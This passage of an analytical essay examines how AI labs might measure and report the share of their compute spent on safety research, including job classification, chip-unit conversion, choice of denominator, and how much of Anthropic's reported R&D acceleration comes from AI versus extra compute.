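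This is one very successful technique, so it is weak evidence about the typical safety project today. frmsaul calls it the canonical example and thinks a fair amount of safety research has the same double use. But frmsaul guesses that making models better at safety research would add little to capabilities, because so much talent and money already goes into capabilities directly. That guess is about overall progress, and it could be right even if most safety projects served both purposes, since a small field can overlap heavily with a large one and still contribute little to its total output.

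Work on capabilities can also improve safety. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment improves as models become more capable, because the model that had the conversation also judges it. With a loose enough definition of safety work, a lab could cite this as a reason to include part of its main training run.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) simulates a lab that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Among the tested rules that hold these shares constant, committing to one before anyone knows how well the safety technology works does little harm, unless safety work also advances capabilities. This suggests that a regulator who wanted to fix a safety share in advance would have good reason to find out how much the two kinds of work overlap at real labs, which Gan's calibration does not show.

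A lab could measure some of the overlap by training two small models with equal compute, using a safety technique on only one, and giving both the same tests of programming, mathematics and general knowledge. If the safer model also scored higher, the technique would count as mixed. This would miss effects that appear only in larger models, and it would not work well for research that produces an insight instead of a training method. But it would give whoever classifies the jobs better evidence than the opinion of the team that ran them.

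### Whether a strict rule discourages useful work

A strict rule can penalise a lab for doing better safety research. Suppose the lab in the invented week moves 20 units from a pure safety project to a mixed one, because its researchers think the mixed project will prevent more harm. Under the strict rule, its safety share falls from 6% to 4%. If the lab cares about the published number, its managers have a reason to refuse the change.

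A safety method that improves products is more likely to reach customers, which also makes it more likely to count as a mix of safety and development work. Researchers under pressure to raise safety's share of compute might therefore turn to studies that nobody can use in a product. Some of these studies, such as tests for hidden goals, would be valuable, but not because they lack commercial use.

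The objection to a loose rule is that it invites relabelling, because nearly every capabilities project has some connection to safety. Better reasoning helps a model spot a fraudulent invoice, and better memory helps it remember what a user told it not to do. Suppose the lab relabels 5% of its pure capabilities work, or 43 units, as mixed, without changing the work itself. The safety share stays at 6% if mixed work gets no credit, but rises from 10% to about 12% with half credit and from 14% to about 18% with full credit.

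Larsen and Dean list misclassified capabilities compute among their biggest worries and point out that this can happen without explicit deception. A team with a target to meet can sincerely classify a doubtful job in the more convenient way. To supplement any outside audit, Larsen and Dean recommend that labs publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to compute, so that readers can judge some of the doubtful cases themselves.

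Under a strict rule, which counts only pure safety work, a lab may be tempted to label mixed work as pure. Relabeling 20 of the 80 mixed units would raise the share from 6% to 8%. But the lab would have to defend the claim that this work does nothing for capabilities, which a single counterexample would refute. Under a loose rule, it would only have to show that the work does something for safety.

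IFP, an American think tank, proposes classifying work by risk instead. It would specify which automated AI R&D activities are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds, and encourage companies to move resources away from those activities once they exceed a threshold. Mixed work that posed no severe risk could then continue without counting against the lab. But someone would have to estimate how dangerous each activity is, which is likely to cause more disagreement than judging whether it improves models. The approach also wouldn't produce a safety share, since an activity can be harmless without making anything safer.

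The strict rule seems better for a limit on capabilities research, because the main danger is work that escapes the limit. A lab that only wants to describe its effort can report 6% pure safety work and 8% mixed work as separate figures and let readers decide how much credit the mixed work deserves. Giving all mixed work half credit is no more accurate than the alternatives, because a project almost entirely about capabilities would get as much credit per unit of compute as one almost entirely about safety.

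## Adding up the chips and choosing the denominator

Once a lab has agreed on which jobs are safety research, it still has to add up hours from different kinds of chips and choose a total to divide by. Either step can change the safety share by several percentage points. Larsen and Dean's proposal, the most detailed public account of how to do this, starts with a log.

### Logging every job

Larsen and Dean want each company to keep a database of all the compute it uses. Every entry gives the type of chip, the chip-hours, the time window and the person or account behind the job. Entries for R&D jobs also record the code and datasets. Entries for inference record the model, the number of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) and the conversation, unless the customer has an agreement that the company will keep no data. In that case the company still knows how many chip-hours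 the conversation used, but nobody can classify it later by reading it.

They illustrate this with a small invented log:

| Type of work | Chip | Chip-hours | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | GB200 | 96,000 | Training script and web text |
| Serving a customer | TPU v7 | 310 | 41 million tokens |
| Serving a customer | Trainium2 | 0.4 | 52,000 tokens |
| Internal inference | H100 | 45 | 6.2 million tokens |
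| Monitoring | H100 | 8 | 41 million tokens |
| R&D | GB200 | 12,400 | Evaluation script and reinforcement learning tasks |

The first job equals 4,000 chips running for a day, and the two R&D jobs account for more than 99% of the chip-hours. The second R&D job could be a safety evaluation or practice material for the next model. If it is safety research, the safety share of R&D and internal inference in this log is about 11%, and otherwise it is close to zero.

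Larsen and Dean suggest that AI and people share the work of classifying jobs. Since a few large jobs can decide the result, people could sensibly check those and leave most of the small ones to a model. Anthropic seems to have automated at least part of the classification. 박 (2026) summarizes the September post for Korean developers in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, and lists rerunning the classifier on a random sample as one of the things outsiders would need to verify the compute figures.

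### Converting chip-hours to a common unit

The log's chip-hours add up to about 108,800, but that total combines hours from chips that do different amounts of computation per hour. Nvidia's GB200, from 2024, belongs to a faster generation than its H100, from 2022. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have a different design from Nvidia's, with grids of arithmetic units built specifically for multiplying large tables of numbers. Anthropic can't avoid the problem by using only one kind of chip. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, it runs Claude on over a million Trainium chips and has arranged to use up to a million TPUs.

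The word "chip" also needs a definition. Nvidia sells the GB200 as a module with two GPUs, so a lab that logs modules will record half as many hours as a lab that logs GPUs for the same use. Epoch AI uses the specifications of a single GPU.

The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* explains as a comparison of each chip's performance with that of the H100. The conversion is a multiplication:

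H100-equivalent hours = chip-hours × (chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed)

Peak speed is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Epoch AI takes these figures from the manufacturers' datasheets. The comparison has to use speeds at the same numerical precision, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Even then, comparing 8-bit speeds will undervalue a GB200 for any job that can use 4 bits, because the GB200's generation can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers and the H100's can't.

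Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That gives an average conversion rate of 2.5 H100-equivalents per TPU.

Suppose a lab's safety researchers use 10,000 chip-hours on H100s in a week, and everyone else in R&D uses 90,000 chip-hours on TPUs. The TPU hours convert to 90,000 × 2.5 = 225,000 H100-equivalent hours, so the total is 235,000 and the safety share is 4.3%. The lab could also add up costs. The last row of the table assumes an H100 costs $2 an hour and a TPU $3.

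| Unit | Safety | Other R&D | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| H100-equivalent hours | 10,000 | 225,000 | 4.3% |
| Dollars | $20,000 | $270,000 | 6.9% |

If the safety researchers had the TPUs and everyone else had the H100s, the share would still be 10% in chip-hours but 22% in H100-equivalents. The unit matters only because the two groups use different chips. If every project used the same mix of chips, the conversion rates would cancel and all three shares would be equal.

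A lab may well reserve its newest chips for large training runs and leave the older ones for small experiments. If its safety research consists mostly of small experiments, counting chip-hours will then overstate safety's share of compute.

### Where H100-equivalents mislead

Peak speed is a reasonable guide to how fast a chip can train a model, but a poorer one to how fast it can write an answer. Peake explains that training passes thousands of tokens through the same part of the model at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. When a model writes, it produces one token at a time, and the chip must read all of the model's weights for each one, so the arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting for memory. A lab can reduce the waiting by handling many conversations together, but the chip still has to read each conversation's stored data.

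The H200 counts as exactly one H100-equivalent because it performs the same number of operations per second as the H100. But it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* it can read 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that this lets it produce up to 1.9 times as much text as the H100 with one widely used model.

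A lab might run 100 of these chips for R&D, with 6 H200s for its safety researchers and 94 H100s for everyone else. Measured in operations, the safety share is 6%. If the lab weighted each H200 by its best result on that text-writing test, the share would be 11.4 out of 105.4, or 10.8%. That would overstate the share if the safety researchers mostly trained models, because the H200's extra memory helps less with training.

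*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The choice of unit greatly affects growth estimates. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. A lab that switched units between reports could therefore seem to have grown much faster or slower than it really had.

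Peak speed also doesn't reflect how well a lab's software suits each chip. Suppose a TPU's peak speed is 2.5 times an H100's, but the lab's code reaches 40% of the peak on H100s and 30% on TPUs. An hour on the TPU then performs as many operations as about 1.9 hours on an H100.

Measuring compute in dollars avoids some of these problems, since a buyer pays for memory as well as arithmetic. But dollar totals depend on contracts, so a lab that negotiated a discount on the chips it uses for training would report a higher safety share even if it ran the same jobs. A lab would also have to decide whether to count the rental price or the purchase price plus electricity.

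*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $770 million a week. That includes serving customers, so the R&D part must be smaller. If safety's share of the R&D cost was also about 6%, Anthropic spent less than about $46 million on compute for safety research in the July week.

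No unit is best for every purpose. Counting operations seems adequate for a lab whose R&D compute goes mostly to training, but less adequate as agents take over more of the work. Larsen and Dean ask labs to publish their conversion ratios. A lab could also publish its share in unconverted chip-hours, so readers could see how much the conversion changed the result.

### Estimating idle compute

A log of jobs doesn't include idle chips. Larsen and Dean count three kinds of idle compute: spare chips that a lab keeps ready in case others fail, chips that are down, and new racks that aren't in use yet.

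The simplest estimate of idle time is capacity minus logged use. A lab with 100,000 chips has 16.8 million chip-hours in a week. If its log accounts for 15.6 million, the remaining 1.2 million, or about 7%, count as idle. The method requires a reliable count of the chips, and it treats any job missing from the log as idle time.

The measure also needs a rule for when chips count as idle. Suppose a fault stops a training run on 4,000 chips for two hours. A log based on reservations adds 8,000 chip-hours to capabilities research because the run still holds the chips, while a log based on activity counts those hours as idle. Similarly, a lab that keeps spare chips only to protect its training runs could reasonably count the spares' idle hours toward those runs.

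### What the denominator does

In Larsen and Dean's example disclosure, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities R&D, 4% to non-capabilities R&D, 19% to serving customers and 4% to safeguard classifiers, while 7% is idle. Another 2% goes to customer traffic that the company later uses for training. One version of their figure describes this 2% as part of the 19%, but then the boxes add up to only 98%. They add up to 100% if the 2% is separate, which means the company uses 21% of its compute to answer customers.

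The table treats all the non-capabilities R&D as safety research and shows the shares that the company could report.

| What the company counts as safety | What it divides by | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | All compute | 4 ÷ 100 | 4.0% |
| Research only | All compute except idle chips | 4 ÷ 93 | 4.3% |
| Research only | R&D and idle chips | 4 ÷ 75 | 5.3% |
| Research only | R&D and traffic used for training | 4 ÷ 70 | 5.7% |
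| Research only | R&D | 4 ÷ 68 | 5.9% |
| Research and classifiers | All compute | 8 ÷ 100 | 8.0% |
| Research and classifiers | R&D and classifiers | 8 ÷ 72 | 11.1% |

The highest share is almost three times the lowest, for the same company in the same period. Adding the classifiers makes the most difference because they use as much compute as the safety research.

Larsen and Dean published their example two months after Anthropic's post and mention Claude.ai and Claude Code when they define the customer category, so they may have based its 5.9% on Anthropic's 6%. But they present the numbers only as an example and don't attribute them to any company. The match could also easily be a coincidence, because the example uses whole percentages. With capabilities R&D at 64%, changing non-capabilities R&D to the nearest alternatives, 3% or 5%, would make the safety share 4.5% or 7.2%. So the example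 doesn't independently support Anthropic's figure.

The choice of denominator also determines which changes at a lab affect the share. If the example company added 20 units of new chips and used them all for customers, safety's share would fall from 4% to 3.3% of all compute but stay at 5.9% of R&D compute. If it instead moved 10 units from customers to capabilities research, safety's share would stay at 4% of all compute but fall to 5.1% of R&D compute. A share of R&D compute better shows how a lab divides its research, while a share of all compute also reflects how many customers it has.

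Total compute and AI R&D compute are easy to confuse. In a single table row, 박 describes Anthropic's measure as safety research's share of total compute, then gives the result as 6% of AI R&D compute. If the example company used 6% of all its compute for safety research, that would be 6 units, 50% more than the 4 it actually uses. The same row gives the 12% as safety's share of AI-driven R&D, which agrees with IT之家 and makes EconoTimes' different reading less likely to be right.

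### Customer traffic that feeds training

When a customer asks a model to fix a spreadsheet formula, the chip-hours spent on the answer serve the customer. If the lab later trains on the conversation, those chip-hours have also produced training data. Larsen and Dean's log has a field for this. The image accompanying their proposal puts capabilities R&D at 66%, which is the 64% plus the 2% from customer traffic.

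In the example, moving this traffic into R&D lowers the safety share from 5.9% to 5.7%. If the company trained on 10 units of its traffic instead of 2, the share would fall to 5.1%. A lab that left such traffic out of R&D could therefore produce training data without lowering its safety share.

Timing complicates this, because a lab may not decide to train on July's conversations until October. It could then correct the July figure or add the hours to October's. Corrections keep each period accurate, but they mean a published share can change months later. Either rule would work if the lab applied it consistently and told readers which it used.

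### Agents and the jobs they start

The example disclosure has no separate box for internal inference, although Larsen and Dean define it as a category. Internal inference includes evaluations, the lab's own coding agents, and a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. Since the boxes add up to 100%, the R&D boxes must contain it.

A lab that left internal inference out of R&D could get a very different safety share. Suppose internal inference makes up 20 of the example company's 68 units of R&D compute. If 3 of the 4 safety units are among those 20, leaving out all 20 would cut the safety share to 1 out of 48, or 2.1%. If none are, the share would rise to 4 out of 48, or 8.3%.

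Agents that start other jobs also complicate the count. In the sample log, the internal inference used 45 chip-hours. If that was an agent that launched the second R&D job, the lab could report 45 chip-hours of AI-driven work, or more than 12,000 if it included the job. The log links agents to the jobs they start, so it can support either figure. Anthropic's 12% depends on the same choice, and a lab that publishes a comparable figure should state which jobs it included.

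### Rented chips and other companies' models

Larsen and Dean's log covers all the compute a company uses, whether or not it owns the chips. Counting only owned chips would miss much of the work at a lab that rents from cloud providers, and would let a lab lower its reported capabilities compute by moving training runs to rented chips.

A partner may also sell access to the lab's model from its own data centres. Counting the chip-hours used this way would enlarge the customer category and lower safety's share of all compute, but not its share of R&D compute. The lab may not have detailed logs of those hours, which is a practical reason to prefer the R&D denominator.

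Research that uses another company's model is harder to count. Lifland points out that a company could use a competitor's public model for its own AI R&D, and that verifying a limit on AI development would require checking for this. The work would run on the competitor's chips, and the competitor would log it only as customer use.

The lab could estimate the compute from the number of tokens it bought. In the sample log, 41 million tokens took 310 hours on TPUs, or about 132,000 tokens per hour. At that rate, 13 million tokens from a competitor would take about 100 TPU-hours. The estimate would be rough, because the competitor's model might be much larger or smaller. If both companies published their figures, anyone adding them up would need to avoid counting those hours twice.

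### Choosing the time window

A training run often starts in one reporting period and ends in another. Suppose that, apart from one large training run, a lab uses 100,000 chip-hours for R&D in a week, including 6,000 for safety. The training run starts two days before the week ends, lasts ten days, and uses 96,000 chip-hours.

| Rule for the training run | Hours added to the week | Safety share |
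|---|---|---|
| Count the whole run when it starts | 96,000 | 3.1% |
| Count only the hours inside the week | 19,200 | 5.0% |
| Count the whole run when it ends | 0 | 6.0% |

The middle rule is the most sensible because it counts chips as the lab uses them, and Larsen and Dean's log includes the time window the rule requires. The other two rules would let a lab improve one week's figure by starting or finishing a run a day later.

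Larsen and Dean suggest a disclosure every two weeks. Readers who combine several disclosures to smooth out the effect of large training runs need the amounts of compute as well as the percentages. For example, a lab might use 6 of 100 units for safety in one period and 6 of 300 in the next. The average of the two percentages is 4%, but safety received 12 of 400 units, or 3%. A lab that doesn't want to reveal its total compute could publish each period's R&D compute relative to the first, here 1 and 3, so that readers can calculate the correct average.

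## Judging the pace of development from compute

Anthropic introduced its compute measurement to illuminate "the resources that power the development of more capable models". A percentage can't do this alone, because it doesn't show how much compute a lab uses. For example, a lab might run its R&D on the equivalent of 500,000 H100s and use 6% of them for safety. If its R&D compute quadrupled over the next year, it could run four times as many capabilities experiments and still publish a figure of 6%.

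To judge speed, a reader also needs the total amount of compute and some way of converting it into progress.

### How much compute Anthropic buys

Anthropic disclosed its total compute and infrastructure costs because it was preparing to go public. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports the figures from the company's amended securities filing. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of revenue, up from about $5.6 billion in the previous quarter, or 48% of that quarter's $11.6 billion revenue.

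Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

Growth seems to have been even faster in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and that Anthropic spent just over 40% as much, or around $6.5 billion. That implies growth of about 3.9-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, Anthropic would have been spending about $30 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, but it was spending about $40 billion.

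Dollars are an imperfect measure of chips because prices change. Epoch AI notes that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026. Anthropic says in its filing that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. If they cost 50% more, all of the quarter's compute would have cost $8.2 billion at long-term prices.

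The bill also includes the compute that serves customers, and the filing figures that Dina reports don't separate it from R&D. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72 in a single quarter, but this is poor evidence of a shift towards R&D. Moving chips from customers to research would lower the ratio, but Dina relays a different explanation from TechCrunch, which linked the weaker margins to expensive deals with smaller cloud providers.

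Epoch AI tentatively estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Forecasts of its data centre capacity suggest roughly fourfold growth in 2026. If half of this compute went to R&D, the opening example would be close to Anthropic's real situation.

The growth may not last. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. If its spending kept quadrupling every year, Anthropic would spend $448 billion in about two years, so it would have to sign many more deals to stay on the trend.

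### Converting compute into research speed

Four times the compute doesn't make research four times as fast, because someone still has to think of the experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a simple formula for this:

pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Greenblatt, uses two inputs, labour and compute, each expressed as a multiple of its starting level. Labour measures how fast the staff work with AI's help. It equals 4 if the company would be equally happy with its current AI or with no AI but employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Compute is the amount of computing power available for experiments.

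The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling only compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37, and quadrupling only compute multiplies it by 1.87. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers two alternatives somewhat plausible:

| Exponents for labour and compute | Pace with four times the compute | Pace with four times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.87 | 2.14 |
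| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.52 | 2.64 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 2.64 | 1.52 |

The safety share affects pace much less than total R&D compute does. If a lab doubled its safety share from 6% to 12% without buying chips, the share left for capabilities research would fall from 94% to 88%. By the formula, that research would slow by only 3%. If a lab quadrupled its R&D compute, it would have to use more than three quarters of the new total for other work to keep capabilities research at its old level of compute.

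Greenblatt's formula assumes that chips and labour can partly replace each other. A team with plenty of chips can try many mediocre ideas instead of choosing carefully, as a team with few chips must. If the two were strict complements, extra chips would not help a team that had run out of ideas to test. Greenblatt thinks the formula is roughly right for changes of less than about thirtyfold, and is less confident about larger ones.

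The formula also covers only algorithmic progress, which Greenblatt puts at about two thirds of all AI progress. The other third comes from larger training runs. If those keep growing at their old rate, quadrupling experiment compute makes AI progress as a whole about 1.58 times as fast (2/3 × 1.87 + 1/3).

Greenblatt also leaves out how research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. The 1.87 therefore compares two labs that face the same problems, one with four times the chips of the other. It doesn't mean that a lab whose compute quadruples every year will speed up by 87% every year. Anthropic's spending nearly quadrupled each year between 2023 and 2025. If research hadn't become harder, the formula implies that Anthropic's pace would have increased by a factor of about 2.6 between March 2024 and October 2025. METR treats those nineteen months as having a single rate of progress,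 which would be a poor description if the pace had more than doubled. Much of the extra compute probably went into solving harder problems.

A steady 6% safety share is therefore compatible with anything from no acceleration to a near doubling of the pace of development. The pace depends on whether R&D compute is growing faster than it must to keep progress at the old rate.

Researchers also disagree about how much faster the staff would have to work to double the pace without extra compute:

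| Source of the estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double the pace |
|---|---|
| METR staff | About 3.5 times |
| Greenblatt | About 5.3 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | About 8 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times |

The lowest estimate, a guess in a July note from METR (2026), agrees with Greenblatt's formula if all progress is algorithmic, since 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2. Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain it had observed. Greenblatt's model gives that result only if the exponent is about 0.25 for labour and 0.75 for compute.

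Greenblatt doubts that Anthropic's survey measured labour in the sense the formula requires, so the figure of 40 may not be comparable with the others. But if Anthropic is right that faster staff make so little difference, compute matters more than Greenblatt assumes, and the amount of compute a lab uses for R&D is an even better guide to its speed.

### What METR measured inside Anthropic

METR estimated Anthropic's speed from its results in an assessment published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the project from 12 August to 29 October. The staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's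 models for free. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

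Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

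Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower claim concerns tasks with clear instructions and answers, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them tracks ability in messier work.

Some of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

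A single jump could have several causes besides faster research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Anthropic might have caught up after lagging on the index, or might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, a sign that the model might be about five times as large. An increase like that would bring forward some future progress, but Anthropic couldn't repeat it every few months.

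METR, which saw the internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, though it calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Interviews suggested that AI working on its own was not yet contributing very significantly to the most important parts of model training, so the 80% mostly reflects AI making human researchers faster.

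Readers can't reproduce the 80% because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, so the assessment independently estimates the speed of development but doesn't check the share of compute spent on safety.

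The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. That date falls in the same week as Anthropic's 6% figure, but readers could not have inferred from that figure that the company might be near such a threshold.

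### How much of the acceleration came from compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. In a reply on 28 November, Tadepalli argued that faster growth in experiment compute explains much of what METR attributed to AI.

Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive. They then have *K* times as many ideas ready to test, which makes each extra chip more useful and gives the lab a reason to buy more. If every extra chip-hour costs the same as the last, Greenblatt's formula implies that the lab should also multiply its R&D compute by *K*. The pace then rises by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, which equals *K*. Labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%.

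Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of the argument written by an AI model, gives the result of applying this split to METR's 80%. AI's part falls to 44%, compute gets 36%, and 20% remains unexplained. The percentages are easier to interpret as multipliers. Since multipliers combine by multiplication, each percentage below is a part of the logarithm of 1.9:

| Cause | Part of the acceleration | Effect on pace |
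|---|---|---|
| AI makes researchers faster | 44% | × 1.33 |
| More R&D compute | 36% | × 1.26 |
| Everything else | 20% | × 1.14 |
| Total | 100% | × 1.90 |

In this example *K* is about 1.67. If Anthropic lost the productivity gain from AI but kept the extra chips, its pace would fall from 1.9 to about 1.43 times the old rate. But perhaps it wouldn't have added those chips to R&D without AI. In that case, losing AI would remove both effects, and the pace would fall to 1.14. METR's 80% is a reasonable answer to what would have happened without AI. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting the effect of a limit on R&D compute. Holding compute to its old path would cut the pace to about 1.51, even if researchers kept all their AI tools.

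Some of METR's own interviews support Tadepalli. Barlark quotes one Anthropic researcher who said people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. Another reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR found that experiment compute would not be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, and Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can add more.

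The argument's weakest assumption, as Tadepalli acknowledges, is that extra compute always costs the same. A lab has to buy more chips, perhaps at a higher price, or take them away from customers and training. If the price rises as the lab expands, it will add less compute, and AI will account for more of the acceleration. The table applies Greenblatt's formula, assuming that a lab keeps buying compute until the last chip-hour is worth only what it costs, and that each unit of progress is worth the same to the lab. The last column still treats 20% of the acceleration as unexplained.

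| Rise in marginal cost when R&D compute doubles | R&D compute if researchers become twice as fast | AI's part of the joint effect of AI and compute | AI's part of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2.00 | 55% | 44% |
| × 1.5 | × 1.40 | 72% | 57% |
| × 2 | × 1.28 | 78% | 62% |
| × 2.5 | × 1.23 | 81% | 64% |

According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. In the table, this is 80% of the joint effect, so even such a steep rise wouldn't bring AI's share back up to METR's figure of 80% of the whole acceleration.

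Anthropic's filing shows that the assumption of constant cost is at least partly wrong, since about half of the third quarter's compute was bought at the higher short-term price. But a 2.5-fold rise looks too steep. Market prices rose by about 30% in 2026, while Anthropic's quarterly bill more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. A lab that couldn't buy more chips would have to take some from serving customers to run more experiments, which could be much more expensive because it would lose revenue. If a third of Anthropic's bill was spent on serving customers, each dollar of that compute brought in about $5 of revenue.

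Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic was slow to move compute into R&D. For AI to account for 80%, Anthropic would need to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if labs weren't constantly thinking about how to allocate compute.

Tadepalli infers this from the incentives a sensible lab would have, not from a measurement of Anthropic's R&D compute. The spending figures allow a rough check. For compute to account for 36% of the acceleration, R&D compute would have to be about 67% above its old trend, but total spending was only about a third above trend in the third quarter. If R&D took a constant fraction of spending, compute would account for about 20% of the acceleration, and higher prices would lower that further. Tadepalli could still be right if Anthropic moved chips from other uses into R&D, but the published totals can't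 show whether it did.

The exponents on labour and compute matter as much as the cost of chips. METR's attribution would be more plausible if labour counted for far more than compute, for example with exponents of 0.9 and 0.1. But according to Barlark's summary, Tadepalli cites Epoch AI estimates that labs spend less on staff than on R&D compute. This is evidence against such exponents, because a lab that spends sensibly would put most of its money into whatever contributes most.

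Anthropic's accounts support this reply. Dina reports staff costs of $1.711 billion for the third quarter. If half of the compute bill was for R&D, R&D compute cost about $5 billion, and staff costs were only a quarter of the combined spending. This would suggest exponents of about 0.26 for labour and 0.74 for compute, close to one of Greenblatt's alternatives. With exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, and a constant price, AI would account for only 24% of the acceleration.

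The comparison is crude, because staff costs include people who do no research and $1.1 billion of the total was pay in shares. The compute bill also includes some labour, since an agent that writes experiment code uses internal inference. Still, the comparison is hard to reconcile with labour mattering nine times as much as compute.

Tadepalli has good reason to attribute some of the acceleration to R&D compute, but the 44% figure is only as reliable as the assumptions about prices and exponents. With reasonable values for these, AI's share of the acceleration ranges from about a quarter to almost two thirds.

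### Training compute and perplexity

The compute used to train each new model is easier to define than R&D compute, but Jared Kaplan's post of 4 December is strong evidence against using it alone to judge the pace of development. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

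A run of that size uses little compute compared with everything else a lab does. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a training run might achieve 40% of this. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours. Anthropic's million or more H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could have finished the run in about three days if used for nothing else.

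The rest of the R&D compute goes into finding out what to train. According to Denain and Wu of Epoch AI, this includes experiments at various scales, producing synthetic data, testing ideas before the final run, and training models the company never releases. Two labs could use the same number of operations to train their models, while one ran ten times as many experiments first. That lab would probably have the better model and improve faster.

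Kaplan's account fits METR's finding that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It also fits Kaplan's remark that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better algorithms have contributed more than larger training runs, but labs need compute to find those algorithms.

Gains from algorithms are hard to separate cleanly from gains from compute. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some usual statistical assumptions could change some estimates of algorithmic progress almost tenfold. Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Some improvements also help large models much more than small ones, so a lab gets the full benefit only when it scales up. Greenblatt's division of progress into two thirds from algorithms and one third from larger training runs is therefore rough. If Kaplan's "dominated" means nearly all, the speed-up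 from quadrupling experiment compute would be closer to 1.87 than 1.58.

Kaplan was responding to the proposal from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to base limits on how well models predict text. The measure is called perplexity, and it is the loss in a different form:

perplexity = e^loss

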